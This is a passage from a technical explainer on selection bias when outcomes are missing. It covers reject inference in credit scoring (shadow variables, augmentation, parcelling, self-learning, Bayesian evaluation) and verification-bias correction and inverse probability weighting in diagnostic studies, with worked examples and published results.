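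### A German bank's 9,780 applications

In 2013, Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer used a shadow variable on lending data from a German bank. The bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. It based its decisions on a scorecard, which added up points for 13 features of each applicant.

The researchers needed one feature that had no effect on acceptance, and they chose the number of months the applicant had lived at their current address, which was the weakest predictor of acceptance (p = 0.939). They estimated that the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were about 939 times higher for an applicant who would repay than for one with the same features who would default. If the defaulter had a 10% chance of getting a loan, the repayer would have a 99% chance.

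In the 2026 paper, Bücker used these data to reproduce all 41 coefficients of the published acceptance model, then checked whether months at the current address predicted default, which the 2013 study had not done. This variable barely predicted default, and adding it to a model of default gave a chi-square of 0.33. A common rule-of-thumb minimum is 10, and chance alone would give about 1 on average.

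The uncertainty was correspondingly large. In Bücker's 95% set, a repayer's odds of getting a loan are between 1.6 and about 630,000 times those of a defaulter with the same file. If the defaulter had a 10% chance, the repayer's chance would be anywhere from 15% to nearly 100%. The 99% set has no lower limit, so at that level the data don't exclude even a bank that strongly preferred future defaulters. Bücker doesn't claim that these sets contain the truth as often as their labels imply, because the standard calculation behind them can fail when the shadow variable is weak. The argument relies on the evidence against extreme values levelling off instead of continuing to grow.

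The weights were also very uneven. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. Even a model of acceptance that leaves out the outcome gave one accepted applicant an estimated acceptance probability of 0.33%, and so a weight of 307. As a result, the 4,000 loans carry about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones, or 154 under the 2013 model, which includes the outcome. Dropping the new customers would cut the largest weight to 50, but the bank most needs to know about those customers.

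### Looking for a better variable

Bücker then checked all 13 features. Four had no significant effect on acceptance, but none of these scored above 3.0 on the test of whether a feature predicted default. Only the credit bureau score passed that test's threshold of 10, with 16.8, and it was also the third-strongest predictor of acceptance.

The same check on Lending Club, an American online lender that published data on the applications it declined, gave a similar result. In 2014 Lending Club received 1,839,397 applications and funded 223,102, of which 41,161 defaulted. All six features that Bücker examined predicted acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted default. Lending Club also had a cutoff. The lowest funded score was 662, and 66% of declined applications scored below that. A check that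 assumes the score has a steady effect misses the cutoff and makes the score look almost five times better as a shadow variable than it is.

These checks can rule out the credit score, but they are weaker evidence against some of the other features. The lender doesn't know the outcomes of the applicants it rejected, so it can only check whether a feature predicts acceptance without holding the outcome fixed. A valid shadow variable will fail that check if the decision-maker has private information, because it predicts the outcome, which is linked to acceptance. In Bücker's simulation, a valid shadow variable predicted the outcome only 1.1 to 2.5 times as strongly as it predicted acceptance. Two of the Lending Club features also predicted default more strongly than acceptance. Bücker dismisses them because they still predicted acceptance, but a valid shadow variable could have done so too.

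### Why a good scorecard leaves no shadow variable

Bücker also gives a theoretical reason to expect the search to fail. Suppose the lender's score is the best predictor of default that its features allow, and a better score always means a better chance of acceptance. If one of those features were a shadow variable, acceptance would not vary with it among applicants with the same outcome and the same other features. The score would then not vary with it either, because acceptance always varies with the score. But a shadow variable must help to predict default, and the best score would use any feature that does, so none of the lender's features can be a shadow variable.

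The variable "months at the current address" fits this account, since it had no visible effect on the bank's decisions and was almost no help in predicting default.

The formal proof assumes that any other reasons for the lender's decisions are unrelated to the outcome. In that case the labels are missing at random and the lender doesn't need a shadow variable. But the same steps work when an officer has private information, as long as this information is related to the scored features only through the outcome.

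The argument doesn't apply to a feature whose effect on default has a form the scorecard can't represent. Suppose that people who have just started a job and people close to retirement are both risky, but the scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each year of employment. The scorecard then misses the U-shaped part of the effect, which can predict default without influencing the decision. In a simulation of this kind, the squared feature strongly predicted the outcome and had practically no effect on acceptance. But to find such an effect, a lender needs to know how the feature relates to default among all applicants, which is what it was trying to estimate. Lenders that replace simple scorecards with more flexible models will also leave fewer of these effects unused.

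Bücker suggests two other situations in which a feature may affect the outcome but not the lender's decision. The lender's score may predict a different outcome from the one the analyst cares about, such as default within one year instead of over the life of the loan. Or the lender may have built the score on earlier or different customers, so that it misses features that matter now. Manual overrides don't help, because they let features influence the decision outside the score.

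The argument also applies only to information the lender had when it decided. Information recorded elsewhere, like the renters' form, could still work if it weren't otherwise related to the officer's impressions.

Chu and colleagues believe that an applicant's number of social connections is a shadow variable in real lending data. They studied 42,777 customers of a company that lends to young salaried workers through a phone app. Their tests found no significant evidence that the number of connections affected acceptance given the outcome. But the company collected data on its customers' phones and social lives to judge their creditworthiness. If it used the number of connections well, then by Bücker's argument that number is not a valid shadow variable.

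Lending rules built with this variable did better than those from three other methods. But Chu and colleagues measured success with their own estimator, which assumes that the shadow variable is valid. Nobody knew whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the comparison can't confirm that assumption.

### What the bank could learn without one

A lender with no shadow variable can still ask how much private information would overturn its conclusions. Bücker does this for the German bank's 5,908 existing customers and for the nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among accepted applicants.

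The calculation sets a limit on how much more likely the bank was to accept a future repayer than a future defaulter with the same recorded features. A ratio of 1 means the labels are missing at random. With any higher limit, each applicant's default probability and each coefficient could lie anywhere within a range. The table uses a limit of 1.65. Positive numbers mean a higher risk of default.

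| Feature | Estimate from loans alone | Possible range at a ratio of 1.65 | Range with 95% sampling error | Ratio at which the last range first includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau class P (the lowest) | 4.05 | 2.78 to 5.31 | 1.70 to 6.88 | Not by 1.65 |
| Self-employed | 2.28 | 0.68 to 3.83 | −0.70 to 5.19 | 1.35 |
| Skilled worker | 1.67 | 0.47 to 2.83 | −0.76 to 4.12 | 1.22 |
| Credit bureau class K–O | 1.33 | 0.07 to 2.43 | −0.72 to 3.59 | 1.22 |
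| Credit bureau class F–J | 0.83 | −0.12 to 1.75 | −0.65 to 2.42 | 1.16 |
| Salaried employee | 1.21 | 0.19 to 2.18 | −0.83 to 3.36 | 1.08 |
| Employment duration | −0.004 | −0.009 to 0.002 | −0.014 to 0.006 | 1.00 |
| Number of other loans | 0.85 | −0.32 to 2.06 | −1.68 to 3.01 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.11 | 1.00 |

Only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class clearly keeps its sign. Three coefficients have no clear sign even at a ratio of 1, which means no private information. This is because the table describes everyone who applied, and the loans provide less information about rejected applicants than about accepted ones. The standard errors are up to 1.87 times as large as those from the loans alone. Bücker has not verified every condition that the 95% ranges depend on, so they could be too narrow.

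A ratio of 1.65 isn't extreme. The loan officer in the first section accepted 56% of future repayers and 32% of future defaulters with identical files, a ratio of 1.75.

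## From the 1970s: lenders infer the outcomes of rejected applicants

A lender with no instrument or shadow variable still has the application forms of the people it turned down. Since the 1970s, credit modellers have tried to use those forms in what they call reject inference. They either guess how the rejected applicants would have repaid or use some of the borrowers to represent them. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, Crook and Banasik attribute augmentation, perhaps the most common method, to a 1978 article by Hsia on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law against discrimination in lending.

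### Guessing the missing labels

In extrapolation, the lender trains a model on its loans and uses it to predict whether each rejected applicant would have defaulted. It then adds those applicants to the training data, with the predictions as their labels, and trains a second model on everyone.

If the first model gives a rejected applicant a 16% chance of default, the lender can label that person as 0.16 of a defaulter and 0.84 of a repayer. Adding these fractional labels to the training data doesn't change the coefficients of a logistic regression, the standard model in credit scoring. Training adjusts the coefficients until the gaps between labels and predictions balance out, and the rejected applicants' gaps are already zero because their labels are the first model's own predictions. *Reject Inference*, a post based on a doctoral thesis that used data from the French lender Crédit Agricole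 Consumer Finance, derives this result.

The lender can also choose a cutoff and label rejected applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk of default is above it and as repayers if it is below. The loan officer in the first section accepted 500 of 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 80 of them defaulted. A model trained on those loans predicts a 16% risk for the 500 rejected applicants too, so a cutoff of 20% labels them all as repayers. The enlarged data then contain 80 defaults among 1,000 people, a rate of 8%, compared with 16% in the loans alone and a true rate of 25%.

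Reclassification repeats this process. The second model relabels the rejected applicants, a third model trains on the new labels, and so on until the labels stop changing. Joanes (1993), in *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring*, adapted reclassification to logistic regression. Each round treats applicants who are likely to default as certain to default, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. According to *Reject Inference*, the predictions stay biased however much data the lender has, even if the labels are missing at random.

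Extrapolation and reclassification both assume that features are related to default in the same way among rejected applicants as among borrowers. If the lender used a strict cutoff, both methods also assume the shape of that relationship below the cutoff.

### Weighting the borrowers, and parcelling

Augmentation reweights the accepted loans without guessing any labels. The lender estimates every applicant's chance of acceptance and sorts the applicants into bands by that estimate. It then weights each loan by the number of applicants in its band divided by the number accepted.

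In the first section's example, the lender accepted 900 of 1,000 applicants with steady jobs and 300 of 1,000 without. The weights are 1.11 and 3.33, so the 45 and 75 recorded defaults count as 50 and 250. The estimated default rate is therefore 300 in 2,000, or 15%, which is correct. The loan officer's applicants all fall into one band, where each loan gets a weight of 2, so the 80 defaults count as 160 and the estimate is still 16%. Augmentation assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band default at the same rate. The officer's private information made this assumption false.

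It also needs some loans in every band, and *Reject Inference* notes that the French lender never accepts people without jobs.

Parcelling allows for private information. The lender sorts all applicants into bands by their predicted chance of default and finds the default rate among the borrowers in each band. It multiplies that rate by a number it chooses, usually above 1, and randomly labels the resulting share of the band's rejected applicants as defaults. It then retrains the model on all applicants.

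The officer's rejected applicants would have defaulted at 34%, which is 2.125 times the borrowers' 16%. Parcelling gives the right answer if the lender picks a multiplier of 2.125, but the lender could calculate that number only if it already knew the 34%. *Reject Inference* calls the multiplier a "prudence factor" and points out that lenders can neither estimate it from their data nor test it.

| What the lender does about the 500 rejected applicants | Estimated default rate for all 1,000 |
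|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 16% |
| Extrapolation with fractional labels | 16% |
| Extrapolation with a cutoff of 20% | 8% |
| Augmentation | 16% |
| Parcelling with a multiplier of 2 | 24% |
| Parcelling with a multiplier of 2.125 | 25% (the true rate) |
| Parcelling with a multiplier of 3 | 32% |
| Labels them all as defaulters | 58% |

Setting the multiplier above 1 also assumes that the people who made the old decisions were good at spotting defaulters. If they had instead rejected reliable applicants from some group out of prejudice, parcelling would mark those applicants as risky and train the new model to do the same. The conference abstract *Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?* raises this danger for reject inference in general.

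### Hand and Henley's objection

Most of these methods are empirical, as Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring*, so other researchers have had to work out afterwards what the methods assume. *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) reviewed the methods of the time and argued that the features of rejected applicants cannot improve a model unless the lender adds assumptions.

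Suppose the labels are missing at random, and the lender wants the coefficients that make its records most probable. A borrower who defaulted contributes P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X) to that probability, and one who repaid contributes P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y = 0 | X). A rejected applicant could have done either, so their contribution is

P(D = 0 | X) × [ P(Y = 1 | X) + P(Y = 0 | X) ]

The bracket equals 1 whatever the coefficients are, so the rejected applicants provide no evidence for one set of coefficients over another. The lender can therefore leave them out.

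Now suppose the labels are missing not at random. The lender wants

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

*An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* (Feelders, 2003) breaks down the default rate among all applicants with characteristics X. From its records, a lender can estimate the default rate among borrowers and the chances of acceptance and rejection, but not P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), the default rate among the rejected. More application forms from rejected people only improve its estimate of the rejection rate.

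Banasik and Crook, in the working paper *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, restate the objection as a dilemma. If one model fits all applicants, the lender can estimate it from the accepted ones, though less precisely. If no single model fits them all, the lender should find a better model instead of correcting the one it has.

Hand and Henley also criticised the use of augmentation when the old scorecard has features that the new one lacks. Suppose the old scorecard penalised county court judgments for debt, and the new one leaves them out. Rejected applicants in a band will then be more likely than borrowers to have such judgments, and will default more often. Kozodoi and Lessmann note that this can happen when a privacy rule bars a lender from using a feature that influenced its past decisions.

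### When the rejected applicants' features do help

The bracket equals 1 because the model predicts default directly from the features. Some models instead describe the features of defaulters and repayers separately, then use Bayes' rule to get the chance of default. Leaving out the rejected applicants biases the estimates of these models.

Feelders gives an example with a single score. Defaulters' scores are normally distributed around 2 and repayers' around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are the same size. The lender accepts anyone who scores above 3. This barely changes the distribution of repayers' scores, but only the top sixth of defaulters are accepted. Their scores average 3.53, with a variance of about 0.2 instead of 1, and they make up 14% of borrowers, although defaulters are half of all applicants.

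If the lender fits one bell curve to the scores of borrowers who repaid and another to the scores of those who defaulted, then applies Bayes' rule, the model gives an applicant who scores 1 a default risk of about 1%, when the true risk is almost 100%. The fitted curve for defaulters is so narrow that a score of 1 seems more likely to come from the broad curve for repayers.

The rejected applicants' scores can fix this. The lender looks for two bell curves, one for repayers and one for defaulters, that fit the labelled borrowers and together match the distribution of all applicants' scores. It starts with a guess at the curves, uses them to calculate each rejected applicant's chance of being a defaulter, refits the curves with those chances as fractional labels, and repeats. This is the EM algorithm. Here the fractional labels do change the model, because the cluster of rejected applicants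 scoring around 2 shows where the defaulters' curve must lie.

In one of Feelders's comparisons, with 150 cases of which 10% were rejected, a model of this type misclassified 23% of the rejected cases and a logistic regression misclassified 29%. With 500 cases, the figures were 20% and 22%. Feelders still recommends logistic regression when there are enough data, because it does not require choosing the shape of the curves. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) also lists having to choose the shape as a drawback. If the low scorers included reliable people with unusual histories, the method would count them as defaulters.

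Another reply to Hand and Henley is that every scorecard is somewhat wrong. For the lender whose borrowers default at 2%, 4% and 8% at scores of 800, 700 and 600, a straight line fitted to the three points predicts 10.7% at 500. If augmentation puts nearly all the weight on the borrowers at 600 and 700, the line predicts 12%. If the default rate keeps doubling, the true figure is 16%, so the weighted line is closer but still too low. Banasik and Crook describe reject inference as insurance against this kind of error, useless at worst. But it can do harm, because heavy weights also make the model rely on fewer loans.

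The lender can also look for real outcomes elsewhere. Crook and Banasik report that in 2002 Ash and Meester used credit bureau records to see how applicants rejected for business leases by one lender had repaid other lenders. This gave a much more accurate estimate of the share of bad leases than using accepted applicants alone. However, *Reject Inference* notes that French lenders do not have such records. Even where the records exist, they do not show how applicants whom every lender rejected would have repaid.

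### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

To test these methods, researchers need to know how rejected applicants would have repaid. Crook and Banasik had this information for 12,208 people who applied to a British lender in 1997. The lender occasionally accepted almost everyone to collect data, and it recorded whom it would normally have turned down. About 35% of the applicants went into debt recovery within a year.

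Leaving rejected applicants out of the training data had done little harm, so there was almost nothing for augmentation to correct. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, which is 0.5 for guesswork. A model trained only on applicants the lender would normally have accepted had an AUC of 0.782 on all applicants. Training on everyone raised it only to 0.784, and augmentation lowered it to 0.777. The lender's normal rule accepted two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those defaulted, so the training data already included many defaulters.

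Crook and Banasik therefore simulated stricter acceptance rules. They built a scorecard from the Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales, and treated only the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% as accepted. The table gives the share of cases that each model classified correctly.

| Share accepted | Tested on the accepted | Tested on everyone | Extrapolation, tested on everyone | Augmentation, tested on everyone |
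|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

A model trained on all applicants was right 73.7% of the time, and approving everyone would have been right 66.6% of the time. The strictest rule lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, and neither method recovered any of that loss. A lender that tested its model on its own borrowers would have believed the model was right 89% of the time. Crook and Banasik call this overestimate the "accept analysis delusion".

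The model trained on the top fifth of applicants lost most of its accuracy because it lacked the default rate for all applicants. Only 11% of the top fifth defaulted, so the model rejected too few people. When the researchers gave it the overall default rate and had it reject that share of applicants, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%. It already ranked applicants nearly as well as the model trained on everyone.

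The scorecard's 26 features might have left little room for reject inference to improve it. Banasik and Crook repeated the augmentation test with fewer features and found little difference, apart from a hint that very small models might benefit when a lender rejects most applicants.

In a further test on the same data, Banasik and Crook combined augmentation with the bivariate probit, the selection model from the previous section. On its own, the bivariate probit performed about as well as an ordinary probit, because it estimated almost no correlation between the unexplained parts of acceptance and default. The combination did far worse. With 20% of applicants accepted, it classified 56.8% of applicants correctly, against 70.1% for the ordinary probit, and it estimated the correlation at −0.99.

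The researchers also worked out why augmentation failed. When 20% of applicants were accepted, the training data contained 1,289 borrowers and 5,157 rejected applicants. The acceptance model would have rejected 167 of the borrowers, and these 167 had to represent nearly all of the rejected applicants. In the lowest band, 37 borrowers represented 4,641 people, so each counted about 125 times. Only 17 of the 167 (10%) defaulted, compared with 39% of the people they represented. The heavy weights therefore made the model unstable without helping it identify bad risks.

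Other tests had similar results. *Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* applied augmentation to models of when a borrower will default and found "negative benefits only". *Reject Inference* compared the methods on three sets of French loans, the largest with 180,000 borrowers. It raised the lender's cutoff and hid the outcomes of anyone below it, and all the methods did about equally well. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) found that augmentation and parcelling were sometimes slightly better than ignoring the rejected applicants and sometimes slightly worse.

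### Self-learning and 1,967 random loans

Newer methods label only some of the rejected applicants. In self-learning, a model trained on the loans scores the rejected applicants, and the lender labels those with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data, retrains the model, and labels another batch. Self-learning assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so that predictions are as reliable for rejected applicants as for borrowers. This assumption is false because the lender selected the borrowers, and any wrong labels from the first round become training data for the second.

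Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, changed the procedure to limit such mistakes. They first drop the rejected applicants least like the borrowers, because predictions for that group are unreliable, and those most like the borrowers, because they add little information. To measure similarity, they use an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a case from the rest, with unusual cases needing fewer. They then label the remaining applicants with a simple logistic regression and train a more powerful model, built from many decision trees, on the result. The procedure can also label more defaulters than repayers, by a factor that the lender sets. Much like parcelling's multiplier, this factor is a guess about the rejected applicants.

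Kozodoi and colleagues could test their method on a random sample. Their data came from Kreditech, later called Monedo, a German company that made small loans in Spain. It had accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047, and had also lent to a random sample of 1,967 people without scoring them. Of the accepted applicants, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% of the random sample.

Kozodoi and Lessmann used the same loans to test an improved version, which labels a random sample of the rejected applicants in each round and stops when the model no longer improves. The right-hand column below gives the average default rate if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants that each model rated safest.

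| Training method | AUC on the random loans | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels based on credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's two-step model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
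| Augmentation | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Improved self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Self-learning was the best method, but it prevented fewer than two defaults per 100 loans. In simulations, where the researchers could compare it with a model trained on everyone's true outcomes, it recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing labels. Most of the gain came from the step that drops unsuitable applicants. Labelling every rejected applicant made the predictions worse, because the errors it added to the labels outweighed the reduction in bias.

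The selection models may have done poorly because the lender, Monedo, automated its approvals, so information missing from the data could have had little influence on who was approved. In a simulation where staff used such information to override the scorecard, Heckman's model did better than self-learning when they overrode more than about 20% of decisions.

Without the random loans, a lender could easily have picked the wrong method. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested on borrowers, labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter appeared to raise the AUC slightly, from 0.730 to 0.733, but on the random loans it lowered the AUC from 0.801 to 0.680. Across 28 variants of self-learning, the ranking by performance on borrowers was almost exactly uncorrelated with the ranking on the random loans.

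For lenders with no random loans, they proposed a measure called kickout. The old model and the new one each accept the same share of a test group, but the new model's group also includes rejected applicants, so some of the old model's choices have to make way. The lender knows how those people repaid, and a good new model should remove defaulters. The formula is

kickout = [ K₁/p − K₀/(1 − p) ] / [ S₁/p ]

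where K₁ and K₀ are the numbers of defaulters and repayers removed, S₁ is the number of defaulters the old model accepted, and p is their share. Suppose the old model accepts 100 people, 20 of whom default, and the new model removes six defaulters and four repayers. The kickout is (30 − 5)/100 = 0.25. Removing ten people at random would give about zero. Among the 28 variants, kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on the random loans. It doesn't measure how the newcomers repay, so a model can score well while bringing in people who are just as risky.

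### Correcting the test instead of the training data

Kozodoi and Lessmann also used reject inference to evaluate a finished model, with much better results. Their "Bayesian evaluation" uses a test set of both borrowers and rejected applicants. The lender's existing scorecard gives each rejected applicant a default probability, which is used to draw a random label. The model's AUC, or any other measure, is then calculated on the whole test set. This is repeated with new random labels, and the results are averaged until the average settles.

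For example, the lender made 900 loans to people with steady jobs and 300 to people without, and 10% of these borrowers, or 120, default. Including the rejected applicants, 100 with a 5% risk and 700 with a 25% risk, adds 180 expected defaults. The total is 300 defaults among 2,000 applicants, which gives the true rate of 15%.

On the Monedo data, the AUC estimate was off by 0.123 with the usual test on borrowers and by 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. The estimated default rate among accepted applicants was off by 3.6 percentage points with the usual test, 3.2 when the borrowers were weighted, and 1.3 with Bayesian evaluation.

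The method relies on the old scorecard's probabilities, so it misses whatever the scorecard misses. In the example of the loan officer's 1,000 applicants, the scorecard gives each of the 500 rejected people a 16% risk of default. The random labels therefore average 80 defaults, and the evaluation produces the same wrong figure of 16%. In the simulations with overrides, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate but stayed much closer to the truth than a test on borrowers.

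Kozodoi and Lessmann estimated the profit from both corrections for an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes. Self-learning added $2.97 per loan. Using Bayesian evaluation to choose what share of applicants to accept added $29.27, because a lender that tests only on borrowers expects too few defaults and accepts too many people. They describe this as the 8% rise in profit quoted in the first section, but $29.27 is 8% of the amount lent, not of profit. It also exceeds the limit in the abstract of the published version, where the gain is at most 5.76 cents per dollar lent, or $21.60 on such a loan. The maximum for self-learning in that abstract is 2.07 cents, so Bayesian evaluation adds more on either set of figures.

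### Confident inliers

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, set a stricter test for which rejected applicants to label. Their method trains one isolation forest on known repayers and another on known defaulters. To be added to the training data as a repayer, a rejected applicant must look typical of the known repayers and be among those a separate classifier rates most likely to repay. The equivalent rule applies to defaulters. Each round adds up to 1,000 people and retrains all the models on the larger data set. The method still assumes that a rejected applicant who looks like a borrower on file would have behaved like one.

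They tried it on Lending Club's loans and declined applications from 2009 to 2012, and compared methods by AUC and by kickout averaged over every acceptance rate from 1% to 100%. Leaving out the rejected applicants gave the highest AUC in most years. The new method gave the highest average kickout in most years, and its AUC was often within 1% of the best. On loans from a second lender, Home Credit, each round tended to raise the kickout and lower the AUC, and the best compromise came after about 10 to 20 rounds.

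The AUC covers only borrowers, and kickout only counts which borrowers the new model would drop, so these results don't establish the apparent trade-off between overall accuracy and performance on rejected applicants. Lending Club recorded nine features for declined applicants, compared with 151 for borrowers. Ribeiro and Raimundo filled in the missing features by copying from similar borrowers, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

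The Home Credit data allowed a better test. All 307,507 people in it had received loans, and Ribeiro and Raimundo simulated rejections by hiding the outcomes of the riskier borrowers. They could have checked how many of the guessed labels matched the hidden outcomes, but they reported only the AUC and the kickout.

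## From 1983: weighting the observed cases

Doctors face missing labels whenever the definitive test for a disease is invasive. A radiologist can scan everyone, but only a biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, and doctors mostly order biopsies for people whose scans look abnormal. The scan therefore influences which patients researchers can later use to evaluate it. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in which each patient who had the definitive test represents several similar patients who did not, the same idea as lenders' augmentation.

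### A scan that looks better than it is

Researchers usually describe a diagnostic test's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which a clinic scans 500 patients.

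| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Biopsied | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| Biopsied, cancer found | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Patients each biopsy stands for | 1.33 | 10 | |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 | 117 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan flagged 50 of the 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It cleared 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But doctors rarely biopsied anyone with a normal scan, so the biopsied group contains too few of the cancers the scan missed.

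Begg and Greenes assume that patients with the same scan result have the same chance of cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans would have cancer. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans would have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the same method raises the specificity to 91%.

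The two-thirds figure needed no correction. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimated chance of disease given the test result is unbiased as long as only the test result determined who was checked. Pearson's correction relied on a similar fact, that a cutoff on the score doesn't change the slope. If doctors also considered something else, such as a family history of cancer, the estimated chance of disease given the scan is wrong too, and the correction has to group patients by that information as well as by the scan result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for patients whose doctors had the results of three screening tests.

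Each of the five missed cancers in the table counts ten times, so the corrected sensitivity depends on very few people. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, it would have been 77%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% among 435 women. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

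They also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 patients, of whom doctors checked 10%, mostly those with high test results. The test's true AUC was 0.750. The corrected AUC was right on average, but the middle 95% of estimates from 2,000 runs ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. If doctors had checked every patient, a study of about 100 patients could have matched that precision.

Researchers still use the 1983 method. *Diagnostic Performance of 99mTc-MAG3 Renal Scintigraphy for Acute Tubular Necrosis* (2026) applied it to scans of 42 kidney transplants, of which doctors had biopsied 25. They had biopsied 55% of the transplants whose scans showed acute tubular necrosis and 73% of the rest. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, so the correction raised the sensitivity, from 93.3% to 94.9%. Both figures depend on a single missed case.

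### Why the weights work

The rule in the table weights each checked patient by one over the chance of being checked, which gives 1/0.75 = 1.33 after an abnormal scan and 1/0.10 = 10 after a normal one. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It works for any average over all of a lender's applicants, including a model's error rate.

Let e(X) be the acceptance probability, and let L be the model's error on an applicant, for example 1 if it predicts the wrong outcome and 0 if it predicts the right one. With n applicants, the weighted estimate of the average error is

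(1/n) × the sum of L / e(X) over accepted applicants

To check it, take the applicants with some particular features X. Rejected applicants add nothing to the sum, so the average contribution of one of these applicants is

P(D = 1 | X) × E[L | X, D = 1] / e(X)

where E stands for an average. The first factor is e(X), so it cancels, provided that e(X) isn't zero. This is where the method needs overlap. What remains is the average error among accepted applicants with features X. If labels are missing at random, that equals the average error among all applicants with features X, and adding up over every kind of applicant gives the error for the whole population.

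Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, proved this for any classifier and any measure of error, and showed how to use it in machine learning. A lender that doesn't know its acceptance probabilities can estimate them by training a second model to predict which applicants it accepted, which requires only the application forms. It can then train its default model to minimise the weighted error. If the learning program can't handle weights, the lender can draw a new training set in which each loan's chance of inclusion is proportional to its weight.

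Some programs don't need the weights. When labels are missing at random with overlap, logistic regression can leave out the rejected applicants, as Hand and Henley argued. Other programs, such as naive Bayes, also depend on how common each kind of case is. Naive Bayes treats features as unrelated to each other among defaulters and among repayers. Zadrozny tested both programs on a standard data set of census records, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data. As the biased sample grew, logistic regression caught up with a version trained on a random sample, while naive Bayes got worse. Logistic regression can still gain from the weights if its curve has the wrong shape, like the lender's straight line in the previous section.

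Tests always need the weights, because an error rate is an average over people and the accepted people are not representative. Zadrozny therefore considers the correction more important in testing than in training. Kozodoi and Lessmann later found the same with Monedo's loans. In an example with a charity's donors, those with higher incomes had a 90% chance of selection and the rest had a 30% chance. The true average gift was 15.62. Over 1,000 random selections, the plain average of the selected gifts was consistently too high, while the weighted averages centred on 15.62 and varied slightly more.

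### The loan officer's 16%

For the loan officer's 1,000 applicants, weighting by the recorded features gives the same 16% as augmentation did, because every loan gets a weight of 2.

Now suppose the officer had recorded whether each applicant made a good impression. The officer accepted 80% of those who did and 20% of the others, and 40 borrowers in each group defaulted. Changing only the probabilities in the denominators gives an estimate of 40/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 50 + 200 = 250 defaults, or 25%, the true rate.

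Zadrozny therefore advises including every variable that affected selection, even one with no direct effect on the outcome. Including them all is safe with unlimited data, but including a variable with no link to the outcome at all, such as a funding squeeze in one month, removes no bias and makes the weights more uneven.

### When a few loans carry most of the weight

Uneven weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose a lender accepts each of 100 applicants with probability 1%, and 40 of them would default. Each accepted loan then has a weight of 100. About two-thirds of the time, the lender accepts none of the 40 future defaulters and estimates zero defaults. About a quarter of the time, it accepts exactly one and estimates 100. The estimates average 40, which is correct, but each one is off by at least 40.

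In general, a future defaulter with acceptance probability e adds (1 − e)/e to the variance of the estimated number of defaults. That is 1 when the probability is 50%, 9 when it is 10%, and 99 when it is 1%. This is why the German bank's 4,000 loans were only as informative as 342.

One remedy is to cap the weights, which is called clipping. With a cap of 20 in the example, the estimates become 0, 20, 40 and so on. They average 8, so the method is badly biased, but the typical (root mean square) error falls from 63 defaults to 34. The lender has to choose the cap, and a lower cap gives more bias and less variance.

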